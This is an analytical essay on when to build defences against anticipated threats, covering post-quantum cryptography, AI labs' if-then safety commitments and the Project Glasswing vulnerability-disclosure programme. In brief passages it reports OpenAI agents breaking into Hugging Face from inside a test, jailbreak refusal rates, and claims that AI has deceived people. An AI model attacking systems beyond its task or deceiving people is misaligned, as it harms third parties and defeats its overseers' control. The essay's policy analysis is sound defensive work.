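These figures depend heavily on assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, which suits a threat that could follow from a sudden discovery. If progress is gradual and visible, an early arrival is less likely. Suppose the threat is certain to arrive between years 4 and 8 and equally likely at any time in between. The median is still 6 years, but a 3-year defence that starts now is never late, and one that starts in 2 years is late only 25 per cent of the time. Defenders therefore need to ask forecasters for the chance of an early arrival as well as the most likely date.

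### The case for waiting

The calculations so far leave out the value of waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it should be included, using the example of whether to develop a natural area. Building over a valley is irreversible, but someone who waits can still build next year, perhaps knowing by then what the valley is worth. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry similarly showed that year that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often.

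Environmentalists often cite the argument in support of caution, because in the valley the irreversible act is also the harmful one. With an anticipated threat, both waiting and acting can be irreversible, because waiting may allow a catastrophe that nobody can repair, and money spent on a defence can't be recovered if the threat turns out not to be real. Sarma and colleagues add harms that are harder to measure. Early regulation of AI can favour large companies over start-ups, hinder the use of AI for defence and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. They also warn that anyone can justify almost any safety measure by pointing to a sufficiently terrible outcome.

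Committing early can even leave a defender less safe. In 2022, NIST was still considering a post-quantum scheme called SIKE when two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke it in 62 minutes without a quantum computer, according to Techzine. An organisation that had already switched to SIKE alone would have been less safe than if it had kept its old encryption, which might fail one day but still worked. More cautious organisations avoided this by waiting for the 2024 standards, but their long-lived secrets remained exposed in the meantime.

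In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. It adds to the evidence dilemma because the defence becomes harder to put in place as the evidence improves.

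Replacing RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography, became much harder as the internet grew around it. Defenders had known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, but they lacked a replacement they could trust.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and cryptographers have found ways to do this. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid schemes during the transition, in which an attacker would have to break both the old encryption and the new. An organisation that had used SIKE in this way would still have been protected by its old encryption. The White House's budget office also wants agencies to plan for "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one scheme with another without rebuilding the whole system. Such measures make starting early less risky, which weakens the case for waiting.

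### Acting now or waiting

How much waiting is worth depends mainly on the chance that it will prove too late. Suppose a threat is real with probability 0.2 and a defence that costs 15 would stop it completely. A defender who acts now pays 15 whether or not the threat is real. A defender who waits learns the truth and pays nothing if the threat is not real. If it is real, the defender finds out too late with probability *q* and suffers a loss of *D*, and otherwise pays 15 for the defence. The expected costs are:

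Act now: 15

Wait: 0.2 × [*q* × *D* + (1 − *q*) × 15]

If the loss is 100, waiting costs 3 + 17*q* on average, so acting now, which costs 15, is better only when *q* exceeds 12/17, or about 71 per cent. If the loss is 1,000, waiting costs 3 + 197*q* on average, and acting now is better whenever *q* exceeds 12/197, or about 6 per cent.

Waiting can be better for the smaller loss even though the defence costs 15 and prevents an expected loss of 20. It passes the earlier test of whether prevention is worth its cost, but that test only compares acting now with never acting. A defender who could wait with no danger of being late would pay 3 on average instead of 15, a saving of 12. The saving would be the same for the larger loss, but there a small chance of being late is enough to cancel it.

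With *C* for the cost of the defence and *p* for the probability that the threat is real, acting now wins when:

*q* > *C*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*p*(*D* − *C*)]

The threshold is sensitive to *p*. For a loss of 100, it falls from 71 per cent to 18 per cent if the threat has an even chance of being real. People who disagree about whether to act may therefore agree about the urgency and disagree only about how likely the threat is to be real.

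The example also assumes that defenders will learn the truth simply by waiting. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that an adversary's quantum computer may not become public knowledge until it is too late. If defenders learn nothing until the harm begins, *q* is 1, and the defence is worth buying at once for either size of loss. The same is true for messages that somebody is recording today and that will still be sensitive when such a computer exists. In AI, open models lag closed ones by a few months, so *q* is high for a defender who waits to see a capability in a closed model before starting a defence that takes years.

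Another assumption is that the defence will cost the same later. It may cost more, because an agency that starts early can replace its encryption when it would be buying new equipment anyway, as the budget office has told agencies to do. If waiting doubles the cost, the threshold for a loss of 100 falls to 64 per cent.

There is more reason to wait if a defence is only partly effective. If it prevents a share *e* of the loss, *D* in the condition becomes *e* × *D*. At 50 per cent effectiveness, the threshold for a loss of 1,000 rises from 6 to 12 per cent. For a loss of 100 at the same effectiveness, acting now is never the better choice, however likely it is that waiting will be too late, because the defence costs 15 and would prevent an expected loss of only 10. The defence must be more than 75 per cent effective before an early start can make sense for a loss of that size.

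An immediate start may also be late, so urgency can weaken the case for a slow defence as well as strengthen it. Suppose that a late defence prevents nothing and that the threat, if real, follows the pattern above, so that a defender who starts now is late with probability 29 per cent and one who waits two years to learn the truth is late with probability 44 per cent. For a loss of 100, acting now costs 20.9 on average and waiting costs 10.5. For a loss of 1,000, the figures are 73.6 and 89.4. Acting now costs less on average only if the loss is greater than about 460. If an immediate start were sure to be in time, a loss of about 150 would be enough.

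The largest simplification is that the defender must spend all 15 at once. Suppose the early work, such as design and planning, costs 3, and the other 12 need not be spent until the truth is known. If this early work guarantees that the defence will be in time, the expected cost is 3 + 0.2 × 12, or 5.4. For a loss of 100, starting now then has a lower expected cost than waiting if *q* exceeds 14 per cent, down from 71 per cent when all 15 is spent at once. For a loss of 1,000, the threshold is just over 1 per cent.

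Under the American plan to migrate to quantum-resistant cryptography, agencies spend 2026 and 2027 mostly on planning and on listing the encryption they use, and NIST must finish a pilot project by the end of 2027. But the plan commits agencies to the full migration whatever they learn about quantum computers in the meantime. This is sensible for systems that handle long-lived secrets, because attackers can already record the traffic and decrypt it later. For systems that only check signatures, the government could reasonably review the migration date as the evidence improves.

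## Which defences fit the time available

A defence that would stop almost any attack is of little use if the attack comes before it is built. As an invented example, suppose a utility can build either a quick defence that takes six months and prevents half the damage, or a slow one that takes six years and prevents 90 per cent. Assume the attack happens once, as soon as it becomes possible, and has the same chance of happening each year. The share of expected damage that each defence prevents then depends on the median wait for the attack.

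| Median wait | Quick defence only | Slow defence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 45% | 23% | 55% |
| 6 years | 47% | 45% | 67% |
| 20 years | 49% | 73% | 82% |

The last column assumes that the quick defence works until the slow one replaces it. If the median wait is 20 years, the slow defence is clearly the better single choice, but if the wait is 3 years, the quick one prevents about twice as much damage. The quick defence does about equally well in every row, which makes it attractive to a utility that doesn't trust its forecast.

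### The anytime rule

Shah and colleagues also prefer quick measures. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible that it will be by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach that a developer could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. They concentrate on measures that fit into the way companies already build models, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it and limiting who can reach its weights. Researchers may still spend years inventing such a measure, as long as a developer can then apply it quickly to its existing models.

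Choosing defences that can be ready in time means accepting weaker assurance. Some safety research aims at theoretical guarantees that would hold for many kinds of AI system. Shah and colleagues think this foundational work could bring greater benefits, but it might take many years, so they leave it out of their plan and accept more improvised methods with "rough edges".

In recent tests, OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusal were the only safeguard, an attacker with five independent attempts would have a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.915⁵) of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore also uses programs called classifiers to screen for dangerous requests and answers, and it looks for abuse afterwards. Several imperfect safeguards can work well together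 if no single trick defeats all of them.

The anytime approach also depends on developers continuing to build AI in roughly the present way. If progress with current methods stalls, much of the research will lose its value, but the danger it was meant to address will also lessen. A change of paradigm would be worse, because many of the measures would no longer apply while the danger could remain.

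The rule makes sense for a company that may need safeguards at short notice, but it would be a poor rule for all safety research, because nobody would then work on the slow defences that do best if the wait turns out to be long.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

A developer's safeguards do little against someone who has downloaded a model's weights and removed the safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers what the rest of society can do once an ability has spread. It describes harm as a chain in which someone uses an AI system dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, or limits the initial harm if it does. Remedy limits the wider damage.

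One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. They list measures for each stage but do not sort them by how long they take to put in place. The last column below is a rough estimate of that time, based mainly on whether a measure requires construction, legislation or agreement between governments.

| Stage | Measure | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Better detection of intruders in control systems | Months, or longer on old equipment |
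| Avoid | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Years |
| Defend | AI tools that find and repair security flaws | Days to find a flaw, sometimes months to install the repair |
| Defend | Networks through which operators share warnings | Months |
| Remedy | Plans and drills for restarting the grid | Weeks to months |
| Remedy | Compensation for victims | A year or more if it needs a new law |
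| Remedy | Backup power and duplicate infrastructure | Months for a hospital generator, years for a grid |

The treaty is among the slowest measures and may have little effect on the attackers in this example. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small groups may be more willing than governments to attack infrastructure because they fear retaliation less. The treaty could still help police find the culprits.

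Drills are quick, cheap and useful however the attackers got in. They also help with the part of the problem an operator controls, how long the power stays off. Duplicate infrastructure does more, since some customers may never lose power at all, but an operator with nine months' notice cannot build it in time. Such an operator would do better to spend those months on drills, shared warnings and the most urgent repairs, while also starting construction to prepare for later threats.

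Remedies are less reliable when the AI system is itself the threat. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that if a society has handed too many important decisions to AI, government agencies could remove harmful systems from critical roles, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so.

### Buying time

Restrictions on who may use a model are among the quickest defences, but they become less effective as models with the same abilities get cheaper to train. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, so no single company's restrictions could have covered them all.

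Bernardi and colleagues nevertheless recommend releasing models in stages, because this gives society more time to adapt. In the invented grid case, the developer's restrictions gave the operator enough time to finish its defence. If the operator had not used that time, the restrictions would only have postponed the blackout.

An operator that doesn't know which threat will come first can choose defences that work against several. Suppose backup power would prevent 60 per cent of the damage from a $50 million blackout. If the only threat is a cyberattack with a 5 per cent chance of happening, the equipment is worth up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 50, or $1.5 million. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of a storm that does the same damage, it is worth up to $7.5 million. The storm accounts for $6 million of that, so even an operator that dismissed the cyberattack could justify most of the spending.

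Measures of this kind build resilience, the capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that when AI companies have strong security for model weights, it helps against many threats, probably including some that nobody has thought of yet. But general measures don't cover every threat. Backup power doesn't stop data theft, and weight security doesn't protect anyone from a model whose developer publishes its weights.

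### Promising a safeguard in advance

A company that can't justify an expensive safeguard today can promise to have it ready by the time a model has a specified dangerous capability. The company also promises to delay release or further development if it needs more time to build the safeguard. These promises are called if-then commitments, an idea Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023.

Karnofsky illustrates this with an AI system that could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches what he calls a tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only in a form that would reliably prevent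 a determined attacker from getting such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree to the promise. Those who expect it soon will expect the safeguards soon too, and those who think it will never exist can expect to pay for little more than testing. The promise also gives a company a reason to estimate when it will need each safeguard and to hire people in time to build it.

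Nobody can safely run the most direct test, which would be to give novices a model and some equipment and see whether they produce a weapon. Researchers can instead set them similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or have a human expert stand in for the future model to find out where novices most need help. Karnofsky says the most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is easier than advising someone through a real project, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. Like Shah and colleagues, he therefore recommends acting on a warning that comes before the tripwire is reached.

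Such warnings have already occurred. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early alerts, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold.

Companies' warnings are hard to compare with one another. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, list the thresholds that companies have published for hacking. A model crosses one of the company Magic's thresholds if it would give a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure to an attacker who has three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. A model crosses Google's threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which the threshold does not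 quantify. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that such differences make it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold and could lead companies to compete by lowering their standards. They propose common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse, based on expected harm.

### How large the margin must be

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 70 points on some test, and the scores of a company's best models rise by *g* points a month. The company runs the test every *d* months, needs *s* months to confirm a warning and *L* months to finish the safeguard. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test, and the company doesn't find out for another *d* months. The warning level must therefore be no higher than:

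70 − *g* × (*d* + *s* + *L*)

If scores rise by 2 points a month, the company tests every three months, confirmation takes one month and the safeguard takes six, the warning level must be 50 or lower. If confirmation requires a year-long laboratory trial, the level must be 28 or lower. At that level the warning would go off for models that are far from dangerous, and the company might soon stop taking it seriously.

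The calculation depends heavily on the speed of progress. If the company sets the warning at 50 and scores then rise by 4 points a month instead of 2, a model will go from 50 to 70 in five months, but the company will still need up to ten to prepare. It can get the extra time by pausing development for up to five months. A promise to pause can therefore substitute for a wide margin, and without one the company needs to start preparing much earlier.

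Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguard, and to pause if they can't meet it. They examined the policies of 12 companies, most of which used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was probably not due to unsolved technical problems.

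If-then commitments also work only for threats that someone has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies scores near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. Karnofsky considers if-then commitments unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's hacking thresholds were tested in practice in 2026. Jackson and colleagues explain that a model reaches the "High" level if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

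| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model it treated as High for hacking |
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed them case by case; paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra; paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
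| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many Astra tasks were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and planned to give only a small group of testers its advanced hacking abilities at first |

Almost seven months passed between the first High model and the first Critical one, but only 25 days between the public warning about Astra and its classification. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. Eleven days later, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The safeguards evidently took longer to install than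 the warning allowed, so OpenAI stopped work in the meantime.

This is how an if-then commitment should operate when the margin is too small. OpenAI's delays were short enough for the company to accept, so they are weak evidence about what any company would do if a safeguard took a year.

However, the two-week training pause followed the break-in, not a test result. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the activities it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring of all training and evaluation that involved tool use, for models at least as capable as Sol. Some of this protection therefore came from responding to a harm that had already happened. OpenAI had also lost part of its margin by running Astra under weaker controls before it realised how capable the model might be.

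### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early set of if-then commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised under the old policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

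Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The levels had proved ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Karnofsky's simple tests had worked as a warning, but no test was both good enough and quick enough to confirm it.

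The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and an uncertain result made a weak case for common rules. The third reason was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would probably require government help.

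An Anthropic executive told *Time* more bluntly that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will also publish non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, reports on the risks of its models. GovAI notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop the biological and chemical safeguards it activated in May 2025.

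In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous, and asked how far it had broken its promises. The LessWrong version quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, who wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. It also quotes a reader who asked for evidence that Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already done, or nearly done, things such as deceiving people that would have triggered a pause under rules written in 2020. The post identifies a real temptation to reinterpret a threshold as models approach it, though such rules are easy to write in hindsight.

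*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky had recommended such an escape clause in 2024 and, according to thezvi, supported the new version. The reply is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise. But it also means that outsiders could never safely base their plans on the promise, because Anthropic was most likely to withdraw it when competition was fierce, which is also when a pause would have mattered most.

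How much the public lost depends on the threat. If attackers can get a dangerous ability from any of several developers, a pause by the leading company delays them only until the next developer catches up, which may take a few months. Anthropic's argument about competitors is fairly strong in that case, but weaker for harm that a company's own model might do during training or testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and stopping that test would have prevented the attack whatever other companies were doing. A promise to pause when a developer can't contain its own models would be worth keeping even if no rival made the same one.

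Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that regulators would have to enforce them. Governments have begun to move towards enforcement. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep the commitments in their frameworks, but companies can also reduce their risk of being fined by committing to less.

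## Giving defenders early access: cybersecurity in 2026

A developer whose model has dangerous abilities can release it, keep it to itself, or give it first to the people who would have to defend against it. Anthropic chose the third option for Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to repair their software before anyone could attack it with a similar model. Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

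This was a deliberate attempt to use a preparation window, and both Anthropic and its critics have published figures on how it went.

### Who had access

About 50 organisations took part at first, mostly makers of software that many others depend on. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of a later Anthropic announcement, reports that about 150 more joined, from over 15 countries and from sectors such as power, water, health care and communications. OpenAI had a similar model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington think tank, the leading American companies at first showed such models only to trusted firms and government bodies.

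Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

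Mozilla was well placed to benefit because it maintains the browser's code, tests its own fixes and sends updates directly to users, whereas much of the world's software has no owner that does all three.

### Repairs fell behind

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. For each one, people had to reproduce the flaw, check whether a fix already existed and write a report, and the maintainers had to design and publish a fix. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked the company to slow down.

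Anthropic said that it was still early and that it expected many more repairs soon. Maintainers did repair more flaws, but new reports came much faster. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the company's totals for flaws of every severity on 22 May: 1,596 reported and 97 repaired. By 2 November, the dashboard showed 5,087 reported and 629 repaired (Anthropic, 2026). The share repaired had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws still unrepaired had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers repaired about 23.

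These totals are imprecise because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without checking them first, so some describe flaws that don't exist, and because it may have missed repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But by November the company had reported fewer than one in seven of the 37,966 possible flaws its models had found, so the maintainers' backlog could still grow a great deal.

Outsiders have found it hard to check Anthropic's claims. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic publicity move and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests he is wrong about that, though better methods or more effort could explain part of it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, because publishing a flaw before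 users have installed the repair would help attackers. It has published a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so others can later confirm that it hasn't changed the record.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the parts of that record after nearly five months and found discrepancies. The dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. The ledger also included 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, which made him doubt the company's claim that over 91 per cent of the findings it had checked were real. Among the flaws in the ledger with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison.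 If the same gap exists in the rest of the findings, only a little over half of the flaws that Claude called serious are serious.

A smaller programme did better at repairing flaws with a weaker model. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributed the speed largely to the companies working on their own code. So for open-source software, the shortage of people to make repairs seems to have mattered more than access to the best model. The American government has begun to address the problem. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearing house that the White House announced in July to verify flaws found by AI, rank them and send them to the right defenders. It had started taking in reports, but the announcement gave no figures for repairs.

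### Why defenders need longer

An attacker who has found a flaw needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but each device stays exposed until its maker passes the fix on and its owner installs it.

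Security researchers have long made up for this difference by keeping a newly found flaw secret for about 90 days while the software's maker repairs it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works only if attackers don't already know of the flaw, if the maker can repair it before someone else finds it, and if attackers need a long time to work out the flaw from the published repair. AI weakens all three conditions. When anyone with a capable model can find the same flaw, keeping one discovery secret gives little protection. The paper therefore examines whether a developer can restore defenders' head start by giving them the whole model first.

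The estimates give the probability that an attacker or defender using a particular model completes each step in a given week. If that probability is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the averages for successive steps add up. With Mythos Preview, the estimates for an attacker are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit, so the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks. For a defender, they are 0.31 for finding the flaw, 0.31 for writing a repair and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the repair takes another week, so the defender needs about 10 weeks.

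The table applies the same calculation to all five models in the study. It covers a single flaw and assumes that both sides have the same model.

| Model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

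Landolt and colleagues write that the attacker is ready before the defender ships a patch, though by their own estimates this is true only with the three newest models. With the older two, building an exploit was so hard that the defender's extra steps didn't matter. Better models have sped up both sides, but they have sped up the attacker more. After shipping the patch, the defender also has to wait for it to be installed, which AI does little to speed up. The researchers allow nine weeks for this, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a known flaw.

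If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender ships after 10.2 weeks and the attacker is ready after 11.7. The defender finishes a week and a half ahead instead of three weeks behind.

### A model of the head start

Landolt and colleagues built these steps into a game with three players: an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first by choosing *W*, the number of weeks for which defenders alone have its new model. It can also release the model to everyone at once (*W* = 0) or withhold it from everyone. The defender and the attacker then compete for 48 weeks, each attempting one step a week. Once the attacker has an exploit, each week of attacks does damage in proportion to the share of machines that still lack the repair. The company tries to maximise:

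*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *c* × *W*

Here *u* is the defender's welfare, the total of damage and defensive costs counted as a negative number, and *c* is the company's cost per week of delay.

When both sides had the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview hardly changed the defender's welfare (from −13.79 to −13.22), while attacks became more frequent. The researchers call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in one place. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47. In this analysis, the defender's protection comes from having a more capable model than the attacker, not from AI being more capable overall. Withholding Mythos Preview from both sides therefore gives the defender no advantage.

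The researchers then varied their estimates 150 times for each step from one model to the next. Releasing a model to defenders early was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, and the share was highest for the step to Mythos Preview.

That range reflects only how far five simulated experts disagreed, not the probability that early release is right. Landolt and colleagues got the weekly success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, read test results and give estimates. The 150 variations would therefore not reveal a mistake that GPT-5.1 made in all five roles. The researchers also took the cost of delay from values at which a limited head start had worked best in a trial version of the game. This favours their conclusion, though they report that a head start remained the best choice for Mythos Preview at all the costs they examined.

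The length of the ideal head start is even less certain. The model puts it at 12 weeks if there is one flaw to repair and 24 if there are two. The researchers solve the game for no more than three flaws, whereas Project Glasswing found thousands. The researchers themselves say the model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

The most useful finding for a defender may be that the ability to write and test repairs affected the damage more than any other ability. This fits what happened in open-source software, where maintainers could not keep up with the reports.

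### How long the head start lasted

The attacker in this game gets the new model only when the company releases it. Real attackers can get such a model in other ways, and Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

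This forecast was rather vague, because the agencies did not specify which ability would arrive in months or who would have it. CyberScoop took them to mean that the public would have broad access to advanced hacking abilities within the year, and noted that they cited no secret sources. That reading proved at least partly right in August, about four months after Project Glasswing began, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on some tests of building exploits.

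Commey's model takes these other routes into account. A head start protects a defender only if the defender finishes deploying a protection before the attacker gets a similar model by some other route, and also before the company releases its own model to everyone. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate of μ per year, attackers get a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years. The probability that the defender finishes in time is:

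μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if the model never becomes public. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the public release.

Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95 a year, so a capable attacker waits a little over a year on average. If a defender needs six months on average (μ = 2) and the head start lasts three months (τ = 0.25), the probability is 2/2.95 × (1 − *e*^(−0.7375)), or 35 per cent. If the defender needs only three months on average (μ = 4), the probability rises to 57 per cent.

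| Length of head start | Deployment takes 6 months on average | Deployment takes 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 57% |
| 6 months | 52% | 74% |
| 12 months | 64% | 80% |
| No public release | 68% | 81% |

If defenders have a three-month head start and deployment takes six months, halving the deployment time helps slightly more than doubling the head start (57 per cent against 52). Extending the head start beyond a year adds almost nothing, because by then attackers have probably found another route.

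These odds may be too favourable. An attacker relying on GLM-5.3 had to wait about four months. If that is the average wait (λ = 3), a three-month head start succeeds only 29 per cent of the time for the slower defender and 47 per cent for the faster one. Some attackers may not have to wait for an open release. In September NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) announced a warning from three American agencies that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale.

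The constant rates also overstate the chance of a fast repair. Leaving attackers aside, a defender with a constant rate and a six-month average has a 39 per cent chance of finishing within three months. But a defender has to complete several steps in order, and is unlikely to get through all of them quickly. If the six months consist of three steps of equal average length, the chance falls to 19 per cent.

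Commey is also less sure than Landolt and colleagues that a head start is the best policy. He compares it with permanently restricted access and with immediate open release, both with and without safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, and permanent restriction in 18.3 per cent. These shares aren't probabilities either, and they changed considerably when he widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. The two studies differ largely because Commey counts the benefits of wide access and Landolt and colleagues do not. Anyone using either result first has to decide how much those benefits are worth.

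### What attackers did

Nobody can observe the attacks that a head start prevents, so the nearest evidence of whether it works is how often attackers used the flaws that AI had found. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 1,061 published flaws discovered with AI tools and found evidence of real attacks on 14 of them (1.3 per cent), about the same rate as for all flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports 126 published flaw entries from Project Glasswing, with a confirmed attack on one.

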